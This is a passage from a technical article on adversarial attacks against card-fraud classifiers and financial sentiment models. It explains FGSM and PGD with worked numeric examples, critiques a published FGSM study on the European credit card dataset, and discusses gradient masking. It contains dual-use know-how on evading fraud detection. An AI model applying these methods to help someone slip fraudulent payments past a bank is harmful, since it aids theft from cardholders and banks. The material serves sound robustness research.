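# Adversarial Examples Against Fraud Detection and Financial Sentiment Models

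## How fraud and sentiment models decide, and what an attacker can change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it, although its true label stays the same. In the best-known cases, pixel changes too faint for a person to notice make an image classifier misidentify the object in a photograph. Card issuers use classifiers to estimate whether a payment is fraudulent, and a fund may use one to label news about a company as good or bad, so people who would profit from a wrong answer have a reason to look for inputs that produce one.

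An outside attacker's success depends on how each model turns its input into a decision and which parts of that input the attacker controls.

### From a card payment to a blocked card

The Fraud Detection Handbook's chapter *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control. In the first, when a customer presents a card, the terminal queries the issuer's server and checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. The second applies blocking rules that investigators write by hand, such as denying any internet payment on an unsecured website. Both layers must finish within milliseconds, so the blocking rules use only the request itself, not the customer's history.

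If the request passes the earlier checks, the issuer authorises the payment, and statistical scoring begins only after that. The system combines the raw record (who paid, where, when and how much) with derived features, which are model inputs computed from raw records. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* gives typical ones: flags for weekends and nights, the customer's average spending and number of transactions over three time windows, and a risk value for the terminal based on past frauds there. Hand-written scoring rules and a trained classifier (the data-driven model, in the textbook's terms) each score the combined record. Payments with high scores become alerts. An investigator calls the cardholder and marks the payment fraudulent or genuine, and the issuer blocks any card under suspicion.

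In this design the classifier scores payments that have already gone through, so a thief who fools it gains time for further purchases. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, so they may never review a payment that ranks below the others in the queue, even if its score is well above zero.

The thief chooses the amount, time and shop, so these are mutable features, meaning input fields that the attacker can change. The thief does not control the cardholder's past spending, which is already on file, or the terminal's risk value, which depends on other people's frauds. Some derived features are partly under the thief's control. For example, a smaller purchase also changes this week's average. An attack on transaction records therefore has to keep linked fields consistent, a constraint that an attack on pixels can ignore.

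### From a headline to a trade

For example, a tokenizer would split the invented headline "Acme lifts full-year profit forecast" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model uses a table to look up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018). The network's layers then adjust each vector based on its neighbours, so "lifts" gets a different vector in a story about profits than in one about elevators. A final layer produces three raw scores, for positive, neutral and negative. FinBERT, a BERT model tuned on financial text, works this way. Generative models may do the same job, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

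Suppose the raw scores are 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, which gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. A simple trading system might subtract the probability of negative sentiment from the probability of positive sentiment to get 0.67, average that figure over the day's headlines about Acme, and buy when the average passes a set level.

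An outsider who writes a press release or a post controls only its words. The embeddings are continuous, but the attacker can only swap one word for another and has to preserve the original meaning. Averaging across headlines also dilutes the effect of any single one, so a mislabeled headline may not lead to a wrong trade.

### Logits, gradients and norms

A toy fraud model makes the remaining terms concrete. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Let the inputs, suitably scaled, be the amount relative to the customer's usual spending, the number of payments today and the terminal's risk. Let the weights be 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, with a constant of −3. For the payment x = (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) the sum is 2.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 − 3 = 0.5. This raw score is the logit. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z) for a logit z, turns it into a fraud probability of 0.62, and with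 a threshold of 0.5 the model flags the payment. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision flips, here the inputs whose logit is exactly zero. (Usage varies. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, write "Logit" for the logistic function itself.)

The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, given the true label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. If a payment is fraudulent and the model assigns fraud a probability of 0.62, the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48.

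Training and attack both use the gradient of the loss, the list of slopes that shows how fast the loss changes as each number moves. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss on a fixed payment, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to raise the loss. In the toy model the input gradient is (−0.38, −0.19, −0.76), so reducing any of the three inputs pushes the model towards a mistake, and the terminal's risk has the steepest slope. These slopes are proportional to the weights. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) points out that the gradient of a linear model's raw score is its weight vector.

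The thief can't edit the terminal's risk but can change it by going to another shop. Spending less is easier. If the relative amount falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the logit falls to −0.1 and the probability to 0.475, so the payment passes.

The perturbation, written δ, is the change an attacker adds to the input. A norm measures its size, and which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm.

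| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ = (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many inputs changed | 2 |
| L1 | The sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L∞ | The largest single change | 4 |

The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use under a stated norm. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every input slightly, while an L0 budget lets the attacker change a few inputs by any amount. Biggio and colleagues argue that the measure of perturbation size should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. For a spammer, that might be the number of words changed. The right measure is less obvious for a card thief, because delaying a transaction by an hour and changing its amount by a hundred euros have no common unit.

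### Why accuracy is a poor guide to fraud detection

Fok and colleagues used a public dataset of 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in 2013. Only 492 of them, or 0.17%, were fraudulent, so a program that labelled every payment genuine would be right 99.83% of the time without detecting any fraud.

Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. On this data, a logistic regression reached an accuracy of 0.99, a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.17, so about five in six alerts were false. Fok and colleagues then altered the frauds that the model had caught, and recall fell to 0.56. Accuracy stayed at 0.99 because the test set held roughly 98 frauds among 57,000 payments, so missing another 35 lowered accuracy by only 0.06 of a percentage point. Precision fell to 0.11 because fewer real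 frauds remained among the alerts. The attack left the genuine payments unchanged, so it added no false alarms.

That attack shifted every field by 2.2, including abstract statistical components that a thief cannot edit directly, so it is better evidence about the metrics than about the danger to a bank.

Precision and recall depend on the threshold, while average precision and AUC measure the quality of the whole ranking. Suppose a model ranks ten payments by score, and the two frauds among them come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is the mean of these, 0.75. Average precision summarises the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. AUC is the chance that a random fraud scores higher than a random genuine payment. The fraud has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so AUC is 0.875.

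When fraud is rare, a model can have a high AUC but a very low average precision. If every fraud in the dataset of 284,807 payments outscored exactly 99% of the genuine payments, AUC would be 0.99. But about 2,843 genuine payments would still rank above every fraud, and average precision would be about 0.08.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be an input with true label y, and let f be the model. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if all of the following hold:

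- f(x) = y, so the model classified the original correctly.
- δ is within the budget ε under the stated norm.
- f(x + δ) ≠ y, so the model misclassifies the altered input.
- The true label of x + δ is still y.

Published definitions often don't state the condition that the correct label must stay the same. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the standard formula, which covers the budget and the wrong answer, and then a case where it fails. Changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" has an L0 norm of 1, the smallest possible for any change. The model may well switch from approval to rejection, but the rejection is now correct because the applicant is a worse risk. A small norm usually means the correct label is unchanged for photographs, but not for tabular data.

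An attacker can change inputs without changing the true label more easily in fraud detection than in credit scoring. A thief can vary the amount and time of a payment on a stolen card, and the payment is still fraudulent. A loan applicant's income and job help determine how risky the applicant is, so changing them can change the true label. In sentiment analysis, adding a single "not" to a headline can reverse its meaning and therefore its correct label.

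*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, counts it as a misconception that adversarial changes to an input should be as small as possible. An input that barely crosses the decision boundary fails if the defender shifts the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker moves it as far past the boundary as the allowed changes permit.

Evasion means altering an input at prediction time, whereas data poisoning means tampering with the training data, which does harm once a model is trained on it. Fraud systems are open to poisoning because their labels come from people. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system*, a bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent only after a customer complains or an investigation ends. A fraud that nobody reports may enter the next training set as a genuine payment, and an attacker who arranged this deliberately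 would be poisoning the model.

Most undetected fraud results from the model's ordinary errors, not from evasion or poisoning. The logistic regression with a recall of 0.92 missed 8% of frauds before anyone attacked it. Researchers can call a missed fraud an adversarial example only if they show that the model would have caught the unaltered version. The attack success rate should therefore count only inputs that the model classified correctly before they were altered. Some studies divide by all the altered inputs, which counts the model's existing errors as successful attacks.

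### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Under NIST's definition, the attacker also knows the training data. Few criminals have such access, and NIST says the main reason to study these attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the model uses but not its weights.

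Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker knows what task the classifier performs and must have some idea of which changes will affect its features. A card thief, for example, can guess that a fraud model uses a transaction's amount and location. But the thief may get less feedback than black-box studies assume. Many of these studies let the attacker see a label or a probability for each query, whereas in the system that the Fraud Detection Handbook describes, the visible sign of the model's output is that the card stops working.

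An untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label, and a targeted attack tries to produce a particular one. The two are the same for a fraud model with two labels, but they differ for a sentiment model, where turning "negative" into "neutral" may only cancel a sale, while turning it into "positive" may trigger a purchase. Older security papers use "targeted" to mean an attack on particular samples or a particular user, and Biggio and Roli keep that usage.

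### From spam filters to gradients

Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could defeat a linear filter and leave the message readable. Spammers misspelled words that the filter associated with spam and added words typical of honest mail. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade, and in 2013 one team reported that its most aggressive strategy against a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on just 0.025% of them. Also in 2013, Biggio and colleagues evaded nonlinear models, including neural networks, by following the gradient of the classifier's score. In December of that year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set out to understand what image networks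 learn. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label and found changes that people could barely see. They named the results "adversarial examples" and found that many of them also fooled networks trained on different data. Random noise was far less effective. Even when it made handwritten digits almost unreadable, the network still got about half of them right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step along the sign of the gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and returns to the allowed set after each, although the 2013 algorithm of Biggio and colleagues already contained such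 a projection.

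## The fast gradient sign method

The single step that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed comes from treating the loss as a straight line near the input. Let L(x, y) be the loss on input x with true label y, and let g be its gradient with respect to x. For a small perturbation δ to n input fields,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε may move each field up or down by at most ε, and wants the added terms to be as large as possible. The terms don't depend on each other, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every field gives FGSM:

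x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the same as g, and the sign function returns +1 for a positive slope, −1 for a negative slope and 0 for a slope of zero. To first order, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the gradient's L1 norm.

This is the untargeted form. In the targeted form the attacker lowers the loss on a chosen label t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

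With only two labels, as in fraud detection, the targeted and untargeted formulas give the same step. Goodfellow and colleagues tested targeting on a ten-class image classifier by starting from random noise and taking one gradient step towards a chosen class. This worked 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. These images fall outside the definition of an adversarial example because noise has no true label to preserve.

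The sign rule is specific to the L∞ norm. Under an L2 budget, the best linear step follows the gradient, so fields with steeper slopes move further. Under an L1 budget, the best step puts the whole change into the field with the steepest slope. FGSM moves every field with a nonzero slope by the same amount, so the result depends on units. An ε of 2 changes an amount by two euros if the bank stores amounts in euros, but by only two cents if it stores them in cents.

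### A worked example

Take a logistic fraud model with five inputs, weights w = (1.2, −0.8, 0.9, 0.5, −0.6) and a constant of −1.0. A fraudulent payment has the values x = (1.0, −0.5, 0.8, 0.4, −0.3). Its logit is

1.2 + 0.4 + 0.72 + 0.2 + 0.18 − 1.0 = 1.70

and its fraud probability p is 0.85, so the model flags it.

For a true fraud, the gradient of the loss is (p − 1)w, here about (−0.19, 0.12, −0.14, −0.08, 0.09). FGSM keeps only the signs, so it lowers the first, third and fourth inputs by ε and raises the second and fifth by ε. Each change lowers the logit by ε times the absolute value of that input's weight. These absolute values add up to 4.0, so the new logit is 1.70 − 4.0ε.

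| ε | Altered payment | Logit | Fraud probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, −0.5, 0.8, 0.4, −0.3) | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | (0.75, −0.25, 0.55, 0.15, −0.05) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.425 | (0.575, −0.075, 0.375, −0.025, 0.125) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.0, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | −0.30 | 0.43 |

The decision flips at ε = 1.70/4.0 = 0.425. The linear estimate of the loss is poor by then, and at ε = 0.5 it gives 0.48, while the true loss is 0.85. The FGSM direction is still the best one, because the loss of a logistic regression depends on the input only through the logit, which is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call FGSM exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation within the L∞ budget increases the loss more.

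The direction of the changes matters even with five inputs. Of the 32 ways to move each input up or down by 0.5, only the FGSM combination gets this payment through. Reversing just the change to the fourth input, which has the least effect, leaves the logit at 0.20 and the payment flagged.

An attacker who wants a safer margin can take a larger step. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses twice the flip threshold, which flips the sign of the logit without changing its size. Here, ε = 0.85 gives a logit of −1.70 and a fraud probability of 0.15. According to the textbook, if the true rule is also linear, adversarial examples exist when the input has a larger margin under the true rule than under the classifier. Otherwise, the change that crosses the model's boundary may also cross the true one, as with the loan applicant who really did lose a job.

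### Why many small changes add up

A change of 0.425 to every input is large when the input values lie between −0.5 and 1.0. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the necessary change shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If n weights have an average size of m, FGSM shifts the logit by εmn, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε regardless of n. The five weights above have an average size of 0.8. With thirty such weights and the same logit, the flip threshold would fall to 0.071. With 784 weights, one for each pixel in an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it would fall to 0.0027.

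That calculation overstates how much extra inputs help the attacker because it holds the logit at 1.70. Extra inputs tend to make the original logit larger too. If the inputs are independent and equally spread out, a typical logit grows with √n and the effect of FGSM grows with n, so the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 5 inputs to 784 then divides the threshold by about 12.5 instead of 157. More inputs still help the attacker, but they help much less against a fraud model with thirty inputs than against an image classifier.

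Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore changes too small for an image format to record. Digital photographs often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Yet the researchers changed the output of GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used ε = 0.25. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of the altered images. A neural network with maxout units, which are piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4% of its altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

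A perturbation of a quarter of the pixel range is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, so people can still read the digits. Whether a perturbation is small or large depends on what the data mean, and a similar defence is harder to make for a bank's records.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Further support came from tests on radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only near particular learned points. These networks misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but their average confidence on the mistakes was 1.2%.

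*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged this explanation by examining how the output of image networks changes along a line from the original input to its FGSM version. If the linear explanation were right, both ends should lie on the same straight piece of the function. They did not, and a line in the FGSM direction crossed more bends than one in a random direction. This weakens the explanation more than the attack, since many short pieces can still slope the same way overall. Logistic regression is unaffected. On a neural fraud model, though, the gradient at the starting point may no longer be accurate by the end of the step, so iterated attacks recompute it along the way.

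### FGSM on card payments

Fok and colleagues attacked a logistic regression, so the exact version of the theory applies to their main result. Their data were the 284,807 European card payments, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released publicly as *creditcard*. To protect confidentiality, the release replaced every original field except the amount and the time, in seconds since the first payment, with 28 principal components labelled V1 to V28. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a set of fields with weighted combinations of them, ordered from the most variable to the least.

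Fok and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the payments and tested it on the rest. Because frauds are rare, they added synthetic ones made by interpolating between real frauds. With full access to the model's gradients, they ran FGSM on the test frauds the model had caught. At ε = 2.2, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

They also trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on the same data. A random forest has no gradient for FGSM to use, so they tested it on the 36 altered frauds that had fooled the logistic regression. It misclassified 34 of them (94%). Before the attack, its recall was 0.95 and its precision was 1.00.

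The random forest's printed confusion matrix shows 96 frauds caught, none missed and five false alarms, which would mean perfect recall and imperfect precision. The reported scores are the reverse, so the labels seem to be swapped, which puts 101 frauds in the test set. The logistic regression's recall of 0.92 then corresponds to 93 frauds caught. The attack made it miss 36 of these, leaving 57, which matches the reported recall of 0.56. The attack success rate was therefore 36 out of 93, or 39%, which is low for a white-box attack using the best possible direction, especially at this budget.

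### How large a shift of 2.2 is

Fok and colleagues describe the perturbations as subtle in their abstract. In the altered payment they print in full, each of the thirty inputs has changed by 2.2 in its own units. The notebook *a02 fraud statistics* lists the standard deviations of the components, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' release gives those of time and amount.

| Input | Standard deviation | A shift of 2.2, in standard deviations |
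|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.96 | 1.1 |
| V10 | 1.09 | 2.0 |
| V20 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| V28 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| Amount | 250 | 0.009 |
| Time | 47,488 seconds | 0.00005 |

The attack moves a fraudulent payment by more than two standard deviations in 20 of the 28 components. Since principal components are uncorrelated, the combined shift can be measured by dividing each shift by its standard deviation and taking the straight-line length of the result, which is about 15.6. That is about three times the root-mean-square distance of a payment from the average payment, which is √28, or 5.3, on the same scale.

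Frauds in this dataset often have extreme values before the attack, and some of the shift brings them closer to ordinary payments. In the printed example, V17 goes from 8.4 standard deviations below average to 5.8 below. But V28 goes from 0.5 below to 7.1 below, a large change that makes the altered record unusual in a new way.

FGSM changed every feature by 2.2, which moved the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time by 2.2 seconds, both negligible changes on those scales. Fok and colleagues observe that time and amount stayed nearly the same and infer that the attack targets abstract features instead of raw transaction details, but the units explain this better. Standardising the inputs before the attack would have removed the contrast between these two features and the rest.

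Amount and time are also the only two inputs that a thief can set directly. The thief's other choices, such as the shop, may affect V1 to V28, but each of these components mixes several original fields. Changing one field therefore moves many components in fixed proportions, whereas FGSM picks the direction for each component independently. Without the original fields and the PCA weights, nobody outside the data's owners can tell whether the altered record matches any real payment, or whether a thief could make that payment.

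Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller changes on the same data in *FraudBench*, a benchmark that shares an author with *Foe for Fraud*, and found a much weaker effect. They standardised the inputs and allowed changes of 0.1 standard deviations, which for the principal components is 11 to 67 times smaller than Fok and colleagues' shift. A ten-step gradient attack on a neural network lowered average precision from 0.683 to 0.598 and flipped no decisions in three runs. The comparison is rough because the models differ and each test set held only about ten frauds. Scores also varied more between runs than they did under attack. Still, the result gives no sign that small changes are dangerous on this dataset.

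### The plateau that should not be there

Fok and colleagues also varied ε. Recall fell steadily as ε increased to 2.2, then stayed at 0.56 for larger values. They took this to be the limit of what FGSM can do.

A logistic regression has no such limit. FGSM lowers the logit of a fraud by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so a fraud with logit z evades detection once ε exceeds z/‖w‖₁. Every z is finite, so a large enough ε reduces recall to zero. Increasing ε further only lowers the logit more, so no fraud crosses back over the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that almost any sufficiently large ε in the right direction produced an error on their maxout network.

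Fok and colleagues offer two explanations, but neither resolves this. The first is that large perturbations create unrealistic records that an anomaly detector might catch, but their experiment had no anomaly detector. The second is that the samples have already crossed the decision boundary, so moving them further has no effect. This applies only to the 36 frauds that flipped, not to the other 57.

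Recall could stop falling for a while if the logits have a gap, with 36 frauds below 2.2‖w‖₁ and the other 57 well above it. It would start falling again at some larger ε. The 57 would need very high logits, though. If the thirty weights had an average absolute value of 0.3, for example, a step of 2.2 would lower each logit by 19.8, and a fraud still detected after that step must have started with a probability within about three billionths of 1.

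Clipping is another possible explanation. Attack software often has an option to keep altered inputs within an expected range, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes, and inputs stop changing once they reach the limit. But all thirty inputs in the printed example moved the full distance. Most of these components also range over tens of units, so clipping at the observed extremes would have little effect near ε = 2.2, and the permitted range would have to be narrower than the observed one.

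Rounding fits the shape of the curve better. The gradient for a fraud is (p − 1)w. Once the logit passes about 17, single precision rounds p to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves that payment unchanged at any ε. Recall would fall until every fraud with a nonzero gradient had flipped, and then stay flat. For the decline to end at ε = 2.2, the absolute weights would have to add up to about 8, or about 17 in double precision, where the cutoff is a logit near 37. Either total is plausible for thirty weights. This is still a guess, but it is easy to check by counting how many of the 57 surviving frauds the attack changed at all. If it changed none, the figure of 0.56 reflects a numerical failure of the attack, and the model is more fragile than the study reports.

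### The missing control

The study did not test random perturbations of the same size, which is a serious gap for a shift this big. If each input moved up or down by 2.2 at random, the effects on the logit would mostly cancel. With thirty weights of 0.3, the change in the logit would still have a standard deviation of about 3.6, compared with the 19.8 change that FGSM achieves. Noise alone would therefore push some of the less certain frauds below the threshold. Without this test, we cannot tell how much of the fall in recall depended on the gradient.

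The doubt is greater for the random forest. Fok and colleagues suggest three reasons for the transfer: FGSM may shift features that the forest relies on, the two models may have learned similar boundaries from the same data, and a forest's voting does not protect it against systematic changes to its inputs. A simpler possibility is that the forest labels a payment fraudulent only when it resembles the frauds in its training set. Moving a fraud by 15.6 standard deviations in almost any direction might then be enough to make the forest label it genuine.

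The 94% also applies only to the 36 frauds that had already fooled the logistic regression. Of the 93 frauds that the logistic regression originally caught, the attack is known to have got 34 (37%) past both models. The forest missed five frauds in all before the attack, so it may already have missed a few of the 36, but removing all five would still leave 29 out of 31, or 94%. Testing the forest on the same 36 frauds with random shifts of 2.2 would show whether the gradient contributed to the result.

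## Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step of FGSM with several short ones and recomputes the gradient before each. With an L∞ budget, a step size of α and T steps, an attack on an input x with true label y runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting point x⁰, which is either x itself or x plus random noise between −ε and ε in every field.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xᵗ.
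3. Move every field by α in the direction that raises the loss: z = xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)).
4. Project z back onto the allowed set. A field that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted value, and a field outside its valid range, such as a negative amount, returns to the edge of that range. The result is xᵗ⁺¹.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete.
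6. If there is computing time left, run the attack again from other random starts. Of all the points visited, keep the one with the highest loss.

It is easy to choose the wrong point to return. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) points out that an attack that returns its final point may discard an earlier one with a higher loss.

Papers use the name "PGD" differently. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tabular data, uses it only for the version with a random start and calls the version without one the Basic Iterative Method. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses "PGD" for both.

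Projection depends on the norm. The perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0) from the earlier table of norms exceeds a budget of ε = 2.5 under both L∞ and L2. L∞ projection clips each field separately and gives (2.5, −2.5, 0). L2 projection multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂, here 2.5/5, and gives (1.5, −2, 0), which keeps its direction. The L2 attack also replaces the signed step with a step of length α along the gradient.

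### The min-max formulation

Mądry and colleagues presented attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, S for the set of allowed perturbations, and E for the average over the data. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. FGSM and PGD approximately solve the inner problem, and adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) approximately solves the whole problem.

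If the true inner maximum is low for some input, no allowed perturbation fools the model on that input. But PGD only finds a lower bound on that maximum, which is the highest loss it reached. The loss of a neural network can have many separate peaks, and a gradient method may stop at one that is not the highest.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss peaks it found lay far apart but had very similar heights. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, though isolated ones might exist. More steps and restarts still made the attack stronger. Their adversarially trained digit classifier got 95.6% of test images right under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

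### Where one step fails

Suppose a fraud model has two inputs, u and v, and its logit is

g(u, v) = 0.22 − u + 2u² − 0.3v

A fraudulent payment has inputs (u, v) = (0, 0), where the logit g is 0.22, so the model flags it. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.4 and needs a negative logit. The slope of g is −1 + 4u in u and −0.3 in v. Both slopes are negative at (0, 0), so FGSM raises both inputs by the full 0.4. At (0.4, 0.4) the logit is 0.02, and the model still flags the payment.

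FGSM used the slope in u at the starting point, but that slope reaches zero at u = 0.25, and raising u further increases the logit. A shorter FGSM step would also have failed, because if both inputs rise by t, the logit is 0.22 − 1.3t + 2t², which never falls below about 0.009.

PGD with α = 0.1 and no random start takes this path:

| Step | (u, v) | Slope in u | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −1.0 | 0.22 |
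| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | −0.6 | 0.11 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| 5 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.02 |

After the third step the slope in u is positive, so the fourth step lowers u while still raising v. The logit turns negative, so the payment passes. The fifth step would raise v to 0.5, but the projection clips it to 0.4. From then on u alternates between 0.2 and 0.3. The lowest logit within the budget is −0.025, at (0.25, 0.4), but steps of 0.1 from this starting point never reach it.

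A linear model has the same slopes at every input, so every PGD step goes in the same direction. With enough steps, PGD reaches the same corner of the allowed box that FGSM reaches in one step, and the projection keeps it there. The two attacks therefore give the same result, as they did for logistic regression in experiments on Lending Club loans. PGD needs ε/α steps from the original input and up to 2ε/α from a random start, which may be on the opposite side of the box.

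He and colleagues gave PGD ten steps of ε/10, which add up to exactly ε. On a linear model, PGD with a random start then moves an input, on average, only three quarters as far from its original position as FGSM does. Their benchmark includes logistic regression, where PGD with these settings can look weaker than FGSM only because of its step count.

PGD's advantage over FGSM on a curved model depends on how much the slopes change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM does nearly as well. On a harder image set, with a budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, their adversarially trained network classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

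### What a failed attack does not prove

When PGD fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget, or one exists and the attack missed it. The attack can easily miss one in the toy model. After three steps of 0.1, the logit is still 0.01, and anyone who stopped there would wrongly record the payment as robust. With a step size of α = 0.4, the attack alternates between (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.4), where the logits are 0.02 and 0.10, so more steps don't help.

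A weak version of PGD can also make a financial model look robust. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked neural networks that score Lending Club loans, using only loans from the rejected class. One network classified 68.3% of these loans correctly before the attack. Its accuracy stayed at 68.3% under an older version of PGD adapted to tabular data, but fell to 0.2% under their new version with the same budget. The older attack shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, while the new one adjusts them according to its progress. The new attack also adds a random start, momentum and a repair of linked fields after every step, so step size may not account for the whole difference.

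Changing the loss can matter as much as changing the steps. Croce and Hein tested an image classifier with a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Their improved PGD reduced its accuracy to 89.48% when maximising cross-entropy, the usual loss, and to zero when targeting particular wrong labels with a loss based on differences between logits.

Cross-entropy can also fail because of rounding, which is the suspected problem in Fok and colleagues' attack. When a model is very confident, the computed gradient can round to exactly zero. Multiplying the toy model's logit by 1,000 changes none of its decisions but keeps PGD stuck at (0, 0). Croce and Hein found this failure in a published defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing its logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

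This is an instance of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on it. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Some of the defences used operations that have no usable gradient. A fraud model that rounded every amount to the nearest ten euros would have the same effect, since a tiny change in the amount would almost never change the score. Others added randomness, so that one gradient did not reliably predict the next, or chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

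Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Success stops rising as ε grows.

The last two describe the plateau in Fok and colleagues' results, so rounding may have stopped their attack. Rerunning the attack on the raw logit instead of the cross-entropy loss would show whether it did, because the logit's gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident.

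A model can pass these tests even when masked gradients are the main source of its apparent robustness, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows with a counterexample. Gradient attacks can also fail on tabular models for reasons that have little to do with robustness. In Simonetto and colleagues' tests on network traffic, where 360 constraints link the fields, one model kept an accuracy of 96.1% under their best gradient attack, but an evolutionary search, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to zero.

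### AutoAttack and current practice

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on how carefully researchers tuned the attack against their own defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a success if any one of them finds an adversarial example:

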